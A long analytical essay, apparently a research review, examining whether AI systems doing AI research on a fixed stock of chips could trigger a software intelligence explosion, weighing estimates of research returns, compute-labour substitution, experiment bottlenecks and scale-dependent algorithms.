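Even perfect measurements could not determine the fixed-compute return, because compute and staff grew together. Suppose Ho and Whitfill's growth rates are exact and were constant from year to year. If experiment compute contributed nothing to progress, r would be 1.1 divided by 0.85, or 1.29. Holding compute fixed would then make no difference, and progress would accelerate. If compute contributed everything, r would be 0.85 and the fixed-compute return would be zero. Both explanations, and every mixture of them, fit OpenAI's history perfectly. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the possible range for the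 fixed-compute return would widen to between 0 and 2.7.

When all the inputs to AI research grow at similar rates, a researcher cannot tell from the growth figures how much each one contributed. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different causes would have produced the same data. More years of similar growth would not help. The researcher needs cases in which the inputs grew at very different rates, or information from outside the growth figures.

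Training data is a third possible cause. AI companies obtained more and better data over the same years, but the OpenAI calculation does not measure data separately, so it counts any gains from data as returns to staff and chips.

Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. In that case, software progress would slow if hardware stopped improving. But the rates could also be similar because investors who expect profits from AI pay for both chips and researchers. For these reasons, Epoch AI does not regard its estimates as strong evidence that software alone could produce an explosion, even though many of them are above 1.

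The OpenAI calculation uses the budget as its outside information, and the budget reflects what managers believed chips and researchers were worth. The budget also comes from a period when researchers were expensive, so compute's weight may be higher once AI systems make labour plentiful.

Eth and Davidson halved r, which implies a smaller compute share than OpenAI's. OpenAI's share would mean dividing their range of 1–4 by three, which gives about 0.3–1.3. The return at fixed compute would then exceed 1 only if the original value were above 3, in the top third of their range.

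The estimate of about 1 by Cunningham and colleagues does not isolate the effect of each input either. With equal growth rates, r is 1 whatever the weights are, but the return with compute fixed can be anything from 0 to 1. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the paper's numbers as a very loose first draft. They say the most uncertain relationship in their model is how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

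### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

A sudden change in the rate of progress could help separate the effects of the inputs if only one of them changed at the same time. Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 show a sudden change in the rate. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case part of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI expresses the loss as log-perplexity, and lower is better.

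In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI research became seven times as fast. Most of the decline before 2026 happened early, when the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models still became much more capable in those years, largely because the company used reinforcement learning after pretraining to teach them to reason.

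Pretraining loss does not measure that kind of progress, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in a reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese news site IT之家 gives some of Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scored 137. An estimate of r that used pretraining loss to measure progress would therefore be far too low for 2023 to 2025, and it might be too high for 2026.

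Some of the change in slope could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer splits text into the units a model predicts. If the new units were longer and harder to predict, later models' losses would look too high, and the decline before 2026 would look too slow. A change in 2024 cannot explain the steep fall two years later, however. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. But Microsoft tested its own model on the same data with the same tokenizer and measured a loss of 0.819, well below GPT-4o's, which is one reason to believe the fall is real.

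### What caused the faster fall

Even if the measurements are accurate, it takes several steps to get from loss to software efficiency. Researchers usually describe loss with a scaling law:

loss = floor + constant × (effective compute)^(−α)

In this formula, the yearly fall in loss equals α times the distance from the floor times the growth rate of effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some text is unpredictable.

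Suppose α is 0.1 and the loss is 0.8, falling by 0.156 a year. Effective compute is then growing about sevenfold a year if the floor is zero, and almost fiftyfold if the floor is 0.4. These values are invented, but OpenAI says it does not know the true floor. The formula implies that when effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss falls by less each year as it approaches the floor. For the fall to become seven times as fast, the growth rate of effective compute must therefore have risen by more than a factor of seven.

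The next step is to divide that growth between training compute and software efficiency, which requires knowing each model's training compute. A researcher would have to do this before asking how much of the efficiency gain came from people, AI systems, experiments or data.

OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This account is the best available evidence about the cause because OpenAI knows what it changed, but it combines research and compute, which a forecaster needs to separate.

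gw (2026) offers a more specific explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research that came together at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to make its pretraining runs larger in the two years before Spud, and once it solved that problem, it could apply the accumulated research and quickly scale up on chips it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation, though not a certain one. It fits OpenAI's own account and doesn't require a large contribution from AI researchers.

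If gw is right, the delay between research effort and its results distorts any estimate of r from these years. The research effort of 2024 and 2025 counts as an input in those years, but its results appear in 2026, so an estimate that ends in 2025 is too low and one that covers only 2026 is too high. Averaging over the whole period could reduce the error, but would lose the sudden change that made the data useful for separating the inputs.

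Better data could also have contributed. Because the test set consists of code, a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will have a lower loss even if its algorithm is no better. OpenAI warns that the loss on code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. The published losses cannot show how much of the fall in 2026 came from different training data.

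Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger role for AI systems that do research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises METR's report on how much AI systems speed up the company's research. Since October 2025, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI systems doing research probably account for most of the speed-up.

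If cognitive labour really quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported of their own productivity, and this alone doubled the speed of research, then the return to labour, λ(1 − γ), is about 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2. In the Cobb-Douglas model, progress would then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips if β were below 0.5. But people may overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case the same speed-up would imply a higher return to labour. If experiment compute also grew faster than before, the return would be lower.

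Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, doubts that AI agents caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later. On this view, each company gained once from a new training method, and neither case is much evidence about the return to cognitive labour.

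METR had access to internal information that might help decide between these explanations, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version of the report.

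## Whether researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute

Growth figures cannot show how much researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips, so we need to look at how they use the chips. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually trains one small model with it and another without it, then compares them. If the method helps, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models before the company risks using it in its largest training run. These tests need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

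Better thinking can save some of this compute. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments to find 20 improvements, and its chips do useful work 40% of the time (all these numbers are invented). With better judgement about which ideas are promising, the team might need only 50 experiments. If it also stops the 30 failures a quarter of the way through, it uses as much compute as 27.5 full experiments. Better code might keep the chips doing useful work 60% of the time. The team would then find the same 20 improvements with about 18% of the original compute.

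AI systems can already help choose experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

But these savings are limited. Even if every experiment succeeded and no chip time were wasted, the team in the example would still need 8% of its original compute, a 12.5-fold saving. Running each experiment on a smaller model could save far more if the results still hold for large models. They may not, because some algorithms work well only at large scale.

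### What AI companies bought as compute became cheaper

Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence of substitution in the purchases of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When compute becomes cheaper, a company that can easily use it in place of researchers will buy much more of it. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function implies:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by roughly 10% times σ. As compute becomes cheaper, its share of the company's budget rises if σ is above 1, stays the same if σ is 1, and falls if σ is below 1.

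Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and training compute from Epoch AI. They used the rental price of chips as the price of compute. Wages came from company accounts where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu's regression gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

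They repeated both regressions with different subsets and measures of the data. The table gives σ, with standard errors from their simulations in brackets:

| Data | Input is research compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
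| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, which is true of the right-hand column, but the evidence for substitution is more fragile. A different calculation of compute prices reduces σ to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is within one standard error of 1. Even a σ of 0.89 would imply only a mild bottleneck, since with equal weights research effort could still rise to about 325 times its present level.

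### Why the same data give opposite answers

For example, a company's training compute and research compute might both grow 1,000-fold over several years, while its staff grows tenfold and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A near-frontier experiment would then need 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it would cost 100 times as much relative to wages.

| | Research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
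|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls tenfold | rises 100-fold |
| Quantity per employee | rises 100-fold | falls tenfold |
| Spending relative to the wage bill | rises tenfold | rises tenfold |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

The company spends a growing share of its budget on compute, and the likely reason depends on what its researchers need. If they need computation, the company bought far more of it as its price fell, as one would expect if compute is a good substitute for labour. If they need near-frontier experiments, the company spent more on these even as they became more expensive, presumably because its researchers could not do without them.

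Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, which weakens both estimates. They assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, so experiments per employee fall only because companies hired more people. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate for near-frontier experiments badly wrong.

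A true ratio of a half or a tenth would not affect the estimate of σ as long as it never changed, because the constant in the regression would absorb the error. But if research compute in the example grew only 100-fold while training compute grew 1,000-fold, σ would be exactly 1 with either input. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its development compute on experiments implies a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times the 1 to 3 that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training, but it also shows that outsiders know little about the true ratio.

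Companies may also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price, such as the discovery that larger models worked better. In the regression, this change in technology would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu tried to reduce such errors by using local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in the price ratio that came from the labour market. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But local wages may have risen in the same years that training runs grew, so this does not fully solve the problem.

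Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The version that uses research compute has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, and σ changed drastically. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### An estimate borrowed from factories

Before these estimates existed, researchers at Epoch AI noted that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research and that complements are common elsewhere in the economy. As an example, they cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that put σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in US factories. With equal weights, that value would limit research to about six times its present speed.

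In a reply published by Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson argues that the factory figure is weak evidence about AI. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital often changes by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply the labour available per chip by many thousands. Davidson also gives several reasons to expect that it is easier to substitute labour for compute in AI research.

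Substitution tends to be easier in the long run. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines for everyone, but over the years firms develop production methods that suit the inputs they have. Charles Jones suggested that this is why a σ of 1 describes long-run growth well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. A sceptic can answer that firms usually adopt new production methods along with new machines, while the AI researchers would have only their old chips. They would also have to use some of their limited experiments to develop the new methods.

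In principle, thinking could replace experiments completely, because enough AI systems working as researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic themselves. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. The AI systems would run on chips too, and would use far more computation than the experiment they were imitating.

Factory studies also compare larger and smaller workforces, so they do not cover workers who become much smarter or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's post imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. If this company progressed about ten times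 more slowly than OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly OpenAI's current level.

Davidson supplies the sceptics' answer to this too: the slow researchers would not have time to use all their chips, whereas OpenAI's researchers keep asking for more, so compute may have become scarce only recently. He still considers the imaginary company the best argument against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, since even slow researchers could use extra chips to search automatically for better model designs. The survey is weaker evidence, because eight people were guessing about differences within the human range. The ceiling in the CES function already applies to unlimited labour of any quality, so smarter researchers can raise it only by learning more from each hour of chip time.

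Davidson also objects that the proposed ceilings are too low, finding a limit below 10 times the present speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Davidson bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, such as design better experiments, stop them early, and optimise every part of the software. Such optimisation would help a washing-machine factory less, and a factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could still accept a low limit. In the invented example at the start of this section, perfect choices and perfect efficiency gave a 12.5-fold saving, so a limit of around 10 is reasonable if experiments cannot shrink.

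### How large experiments need to be

The same commenter points out that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four at most. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a hard bottleneck, and compute's share of companies' budgets should have shrunk. Whitfill replied that compute also became much cheaper, so the ratio of compute to labour would have risen unless the two were perfect complements. Davidson found this argument against a low σ compelling for total compute, but less so for near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

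Davidson had already argued that the history of near-frontier experiments supports the view that researchers can substitute for scarce compute. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

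One reply is that each company may still run as many experiments as before. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still put half that amount into 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. Davidson guesses that the number of experiments per company stayed level or fell a little, while research labour, adjusted for crowding and quality, grew perhaps tenfold. With a σ of about 0.7 and equal starting weights, 10% more labour would then raise research effort by about 3%, down from about 5% before. Labour would still be useful, and the growth in staff could have kept progress going.

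Mid-sized experiments also became far more plentiful during the same decade. Suppose the size of a useful experiment grows in proportion to the largest training run raised to a power, s. When s is 1, researchers need near-frontier experiments, and when s is 0, experiments of a fixed size remain useful for ever. The table assumes that experiment compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, as the commenter estimates, and that the largest training run grew by nine, which is an invented figure:

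| s | Growth in the size of a useful experiment | Change in the number of useful experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a billionfold | falls tenfold |
| 0.5 | about 32,000-fold | rises about 3,200-fold |
| 0 | none | rises 100-million-fold |

Steady progress over the decade is therefore evidence against an s of 1, but it is equally consistent with an s of 0.5 and an s of 0. The difference matters once the stock of chips is fixed, because doubling software efficiency then multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^(1−s). This makes 1 − s the same quantity as q, the rate at which better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If labour and experiments are complements, the fixed-compute return tends towards r × (1 − s). With an s of 0.5, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating.

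Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve these predictions. But as the largest models keep growing, they may learn little from small experiments about what works at that scale.

Davidson concluded that σ for AI research probably lies between about 0.83 and 1, and very tentatively put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without additional hardware. That is about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks. It equals five years of progress if software improves tenfold a year, and more than ten years if it improves threefold. An acceleration that ended after a thousandfold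 gain would not count, so the 10–40% range is not an estimate of the probability that the fixed-compute return exceeds 1.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Even with unlimited compute, experiments would take time. If ten experiments take a month each and each depends on the result of the one before, they take ten months, however many people and chips a company has. With more chips, a company can run more series of experiments at once, but as Trammell explains, shortening each series requires better technology, such as faster chips. A company also cannot avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many even to store.

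Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence about how much such delays would limit progress. If each new generation of models takes three months of research and three months of training, instant research would only double the number of generations per year. A developer could also shorten the training run to a month, which on the same chips means a third of the compute. If software had become ten times as efficient since the last model, the new model would still have more than three times the last one's effective compute. Chan and colleagues also mention that developers could avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training.

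Davidson rejects the idea that waiting for experiments makes the returns to effort diminish so steeply that progress could hardly become ten times faster. In other sciences, the same formula would imply that expanding research eventually becomes pointless, and that has never happened. However, other sciences have generally expanded over decades, which left time for one experiment to follow another, whereas automation might multiply research labour within months.

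Trammell's model limits how much research effort, E, can be useful at once. With P as that limit, the Jones equation becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × min(E, P)^λ

In Trammell's example of a robot factory, no number of engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at the same time, so P would be higher.

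Suppose AI systems do all the research on fixed chips, so that E grows in proportion to A, while P grows in proportion to A^p. If p is below 1, P eventually becomes the scarcer of the two, and from then on progress accelerates only if p is larger than 1/r. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is 2, and the results are:

| p | Growth rate after each doubling of A |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | about 19% faster |
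| 0.7 | about 7% faster |
| 0.5 | unchanged |
| 0.4 | about 3% slower |

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies need no training, and they can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the amount of research that can proceed in parallel. In the equation, the increase would raise P and delay when P becomes scarce, but leave p unchanged. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

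### How to measure substitution directly

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but note that it would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

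The survey could help to establish the weights of the two inputs, but it would reveal little about σ, because doubling one input is too small a change. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming equal weights:

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7 | 1.38 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
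| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 35 times |

No manager could reliably tell a 38% improvement from a 47% one, but the difference would be obvious with a hundred times the labour. A company can add that much labour to a small project if the researchers are AI agents. Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger groups of agents try to train a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently. The test could also measure σ if the groups' compute budgets varied too. It would not show whether the agents' discoveries work in frontier models, which a company would have to check by trying a sample of them in much larger training runs.

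How companies divide their own chips between experiments and AI researchers may also provide evidence about σ. The same chip can run either, so comparing the two does not require wages or rental prices. As AI researchers become more efficient, a company that minimises its costs should give them a growing share of its chips if σ is above 1 and a shrinking share if σ is below 1. Tadepalli leaves this division of compute to future research.

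According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have grown because labour and experiments are substitutes, but AI systems also learned to do new kinds of work in those months, which would have increased it even if the two were complements. OpenAI's figure leaves out the starting share, and Cunningham and colleagues think spending on AI systems that do research is probably still small compared with spending on human staff and experiments.

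## Algorithms that gain more at larger training scale

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the largest training run, and some algorithms save more compute in larger runs. The measured efficiency of such an algorithm rises as training runs grow, even if researchers discover nothing new. This part of software progress stops once the runs stop growing, no matter how many AI systems are doing research.

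Measured rates of software progress are hard to explain unless some algorithms gain more at larger training scale. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data explains part of this discrepancy and algorithms whose gains grow with scale explain another part.

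### How a steeper curve produces progress

Suppose a researcher uses one algorithm to train models of many sizes, subtracts the part of the loss that no model can remove, and plots the rest against training compute on logarithmic axes. The points lie roughly on a straight line that slopes downwards. A better algorithm may shift this line to the left without changing its slope, which saves the same proportion of compute in every run. It may also make the line steeper, in which case the proportion saved grows with the size of the run.

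An algorithm is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. If C is training compute, the two lines are:

old algorithm: loss above the floor = a × C^(−α₁)

new algorithm: loss above the floor = b × C^(−α₂)

Setting the losses equal and dividing the old algorithm's compute by the new one's gives:

compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

With invented exponents of 0.06 for the old algorithm and 0.08 for the new one, the efficiency gain is proportional to the cube root of training compute. If the new algorithm is 6 times as efficient as the old one at 10^15 operations, it is 60 times as efficient at 10^18 and 600 times at 10^21. A developer who quadruples training compute every year would see efficiency grow by 59% a year. A forecaster might credit the developer's researchers with this growth, even though they made their only discovery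 in the first year.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

An earlier study led by Ho estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions produced this gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

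| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better optimiser (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A better way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A better activation function | 1.17 |
| A better schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The improvements were worth even less in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them at once, they expected efficiency to fall by a factor of 3.55, the product of the separate gains, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compare undoing improvements this way to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved.

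Together, the tested changes, including the Transformer, made small models 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

Compared with a Transformer built from older components, a modern one saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size tested. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017, grew with scale. In the paper's first version, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations, and 26 to 28 times as efficient as runs approached 10^17. A revised version gives 7.9 and 29 for the same two levels of loss, and extrapolates to a gain of 77 at the training compute of 2017.

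The second scale-dependent change concerned whether to use a given amount of compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a study of a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from published scaling laws instead of measuring it, and they do not know how many developers followed the older advice.

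In the revised version, the total gain for a leading 2023 model is a factor of 3,360. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the change in training budgets for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. In the first version, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while a leading model of 2023 used about 10^22. Epoch AI considers this a serious weakness, since the relationship between gain and scale might change with scale. A small error in the exponent also matters, because if the gain grows with compute to the power 0.44 or 0.24 instead of 0.34, the result changes by a factor of three over five orders of magnitude.

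Poor tuning could have caused some of the gap as well. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper line. Gundlach and colleagues reported a total of 6,930 for 2023 in their conference abstract. The revised version included larger LSTMs, and its total was about half as large. The change matters less for r, which depends on the growth rate, because halving the total lowers the yearly growth rate, measured in logarithms, by only 8%.

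### Progress at constant training compute

Calculating the gain at a fixed 10^18 operations shows how much of the progress would have happened without larger training runs. Gundlach's 2026 post *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts this gain at 155 for 2012 to 2023. The table compares it with the gains for leading models. All the gains are measured from an LSTM of a kind available in 2012.

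| Training compute | Gain | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of 2025 (first version) | 21,400 | 2012–2025 | 2.15-fold | 10.8 months |
| Leading models of 2023 (first version) | 6,930 | 2012–2023 | 2.23-fold | 10.3 months |
| Leading models of 2023 (revised version) | 3,360 | 2012–2023 | 2.09-fold | 11.3 months |
| Fixed at 10^18 operations | 155 | 2012–2023 | 1.58-fold | 18.1 months |

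Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) dates the 21,400-fold and 155-fold gains to 2017 to 2025, the period that the paper's first version mentions alongside the larger figure. These dates give doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, which imply that progress is roughly half as fast at constant compute. But both gains start from the LSTM, and Gundlach's later post counts the 155-fold gain from 2012. If both periods begin in 2012, as in the table, both doubling times are longer and progress at constant compute is closer to 40% slower.

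If holding training compute constant halves the growth rate of software efficiency while research effort grows as before, r also halves. The measured r must then be above 2 for progress to accelerate, or above 1.7 if the growth rate falls by 40% instead. The estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's growth would fall to 0.48 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.

This correction is separate from the one for scarce experiments, which make algorithms harder to discover. A limit on training compute reduces the value of some algorithms after they are discovered. If each halves the return, the measured r has to be above 4 for the corrected r to stay above 1. But Eth and Davidson's lower range for r already allows for past growth in compute, so halving it again may correct for the same thing twice.

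The correction also depends on how researchers measured software progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for example, measure the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. An unchanged algorithm needs the same compute to reach that level every year, so a steep scaling curve alone cannot make it look as if the algorithm has improved. Cunningham and colleagues also use a fixed level, reporting that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. These rates may be too high for other reasons, but there is less reason to halve a value of r based on them.

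Growth in training scale most affects measurements of algorithmic progress that use an old algorithm as the baseline. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger Transformers without changing the design. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a basic Transformer. A comparison with LSTMs is therefore of little use in predicting the next doubling in efficiency from AI systems that do research, because those systems have to improve on the software they already run.

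### Progress on one small model

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips of the same type. The data and the model's size stay the same. Gundlach estimated that the number of operations used in record-setting runs fell about 30-fold. Almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, and running the chips more efficiently contributed only a factor of 1.1.

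The speedrun competition began in 2024, but Gundlach treats it as a stand-in for all progress on such models since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Spread over seven years, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, almost the same as the 1.58-fold for models trained with 10^18 operations. The agreement is partly luck, because most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs, which happened before the period the speedrun represents. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the paper's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain.

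Gundlach offers several explanations for this gap. Some speedrun tricks may not work on larger models, contestants may have tuned their methods too closely to the benchmark, and the paper probably missed some useful inventions. If it missed many, researchers kept finding improvements that did not need larger training runs, and the paper understates progress at constant compute. The speedrun gains did not depend strongly on scale and were slightly larger for the smaller models.

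The 1.6-fold annual rate excludes gains from better data. When Gundlach includes rough estimates of the gains from data and from using it well, the total gain rises from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. In the OpenAI calculation, 1.6-fold a year would give an r of about 0.41, and 2.2-fold would give about 0.69. Whether a forecaster counts data as software therefore matters about as much as whether training compute is constant.

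### Whether discovery needs large runs

A company with fixed compute may struggle to find new scale-dependent algorithms if their benefits appear only in large runs. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by dividing past inventions into two groups. Compute-independent inventions help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or even hurt performance in small models but bring large gains in big ones.

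They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent, with a 20- to 50-fold gain. In one comparison, the best earlier English-to-German translation system took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18. They also put mixture-of-experts models in this group and estimated a gain of about sevenfold. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text.

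Sanderson and colleagues then trained small models of two sizes. The compute-independent inventions together gave gains of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse than the baseline, while the larger models matched it. This fits the classification, but the experiments showed no gain from the compute-dependent inventions, so the evidence for their large benefits at scale still comes from published results.

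Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concludes from this work that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. Sanderson and colleagues are more cautious about how much compute development needs. They classify an invention by the scale at which it brings its main benefits, and they note that inventions that help most at large scale are often first identified in small experiments. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, had already been useful at smaller scales.

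The experiments with LSTMs also count against the strong conclusion. Much of the evidence that the Transformer's gain kept growing depends on the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. If that extrapolation is right, tiny models were enough to show that the Transformer had a steeper curve, and AI researchers could look for other steep curves by testing each idea at several small sizes. Small tests would still miss an algorithm that looks useless until the models are large, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such algorithms may exist.

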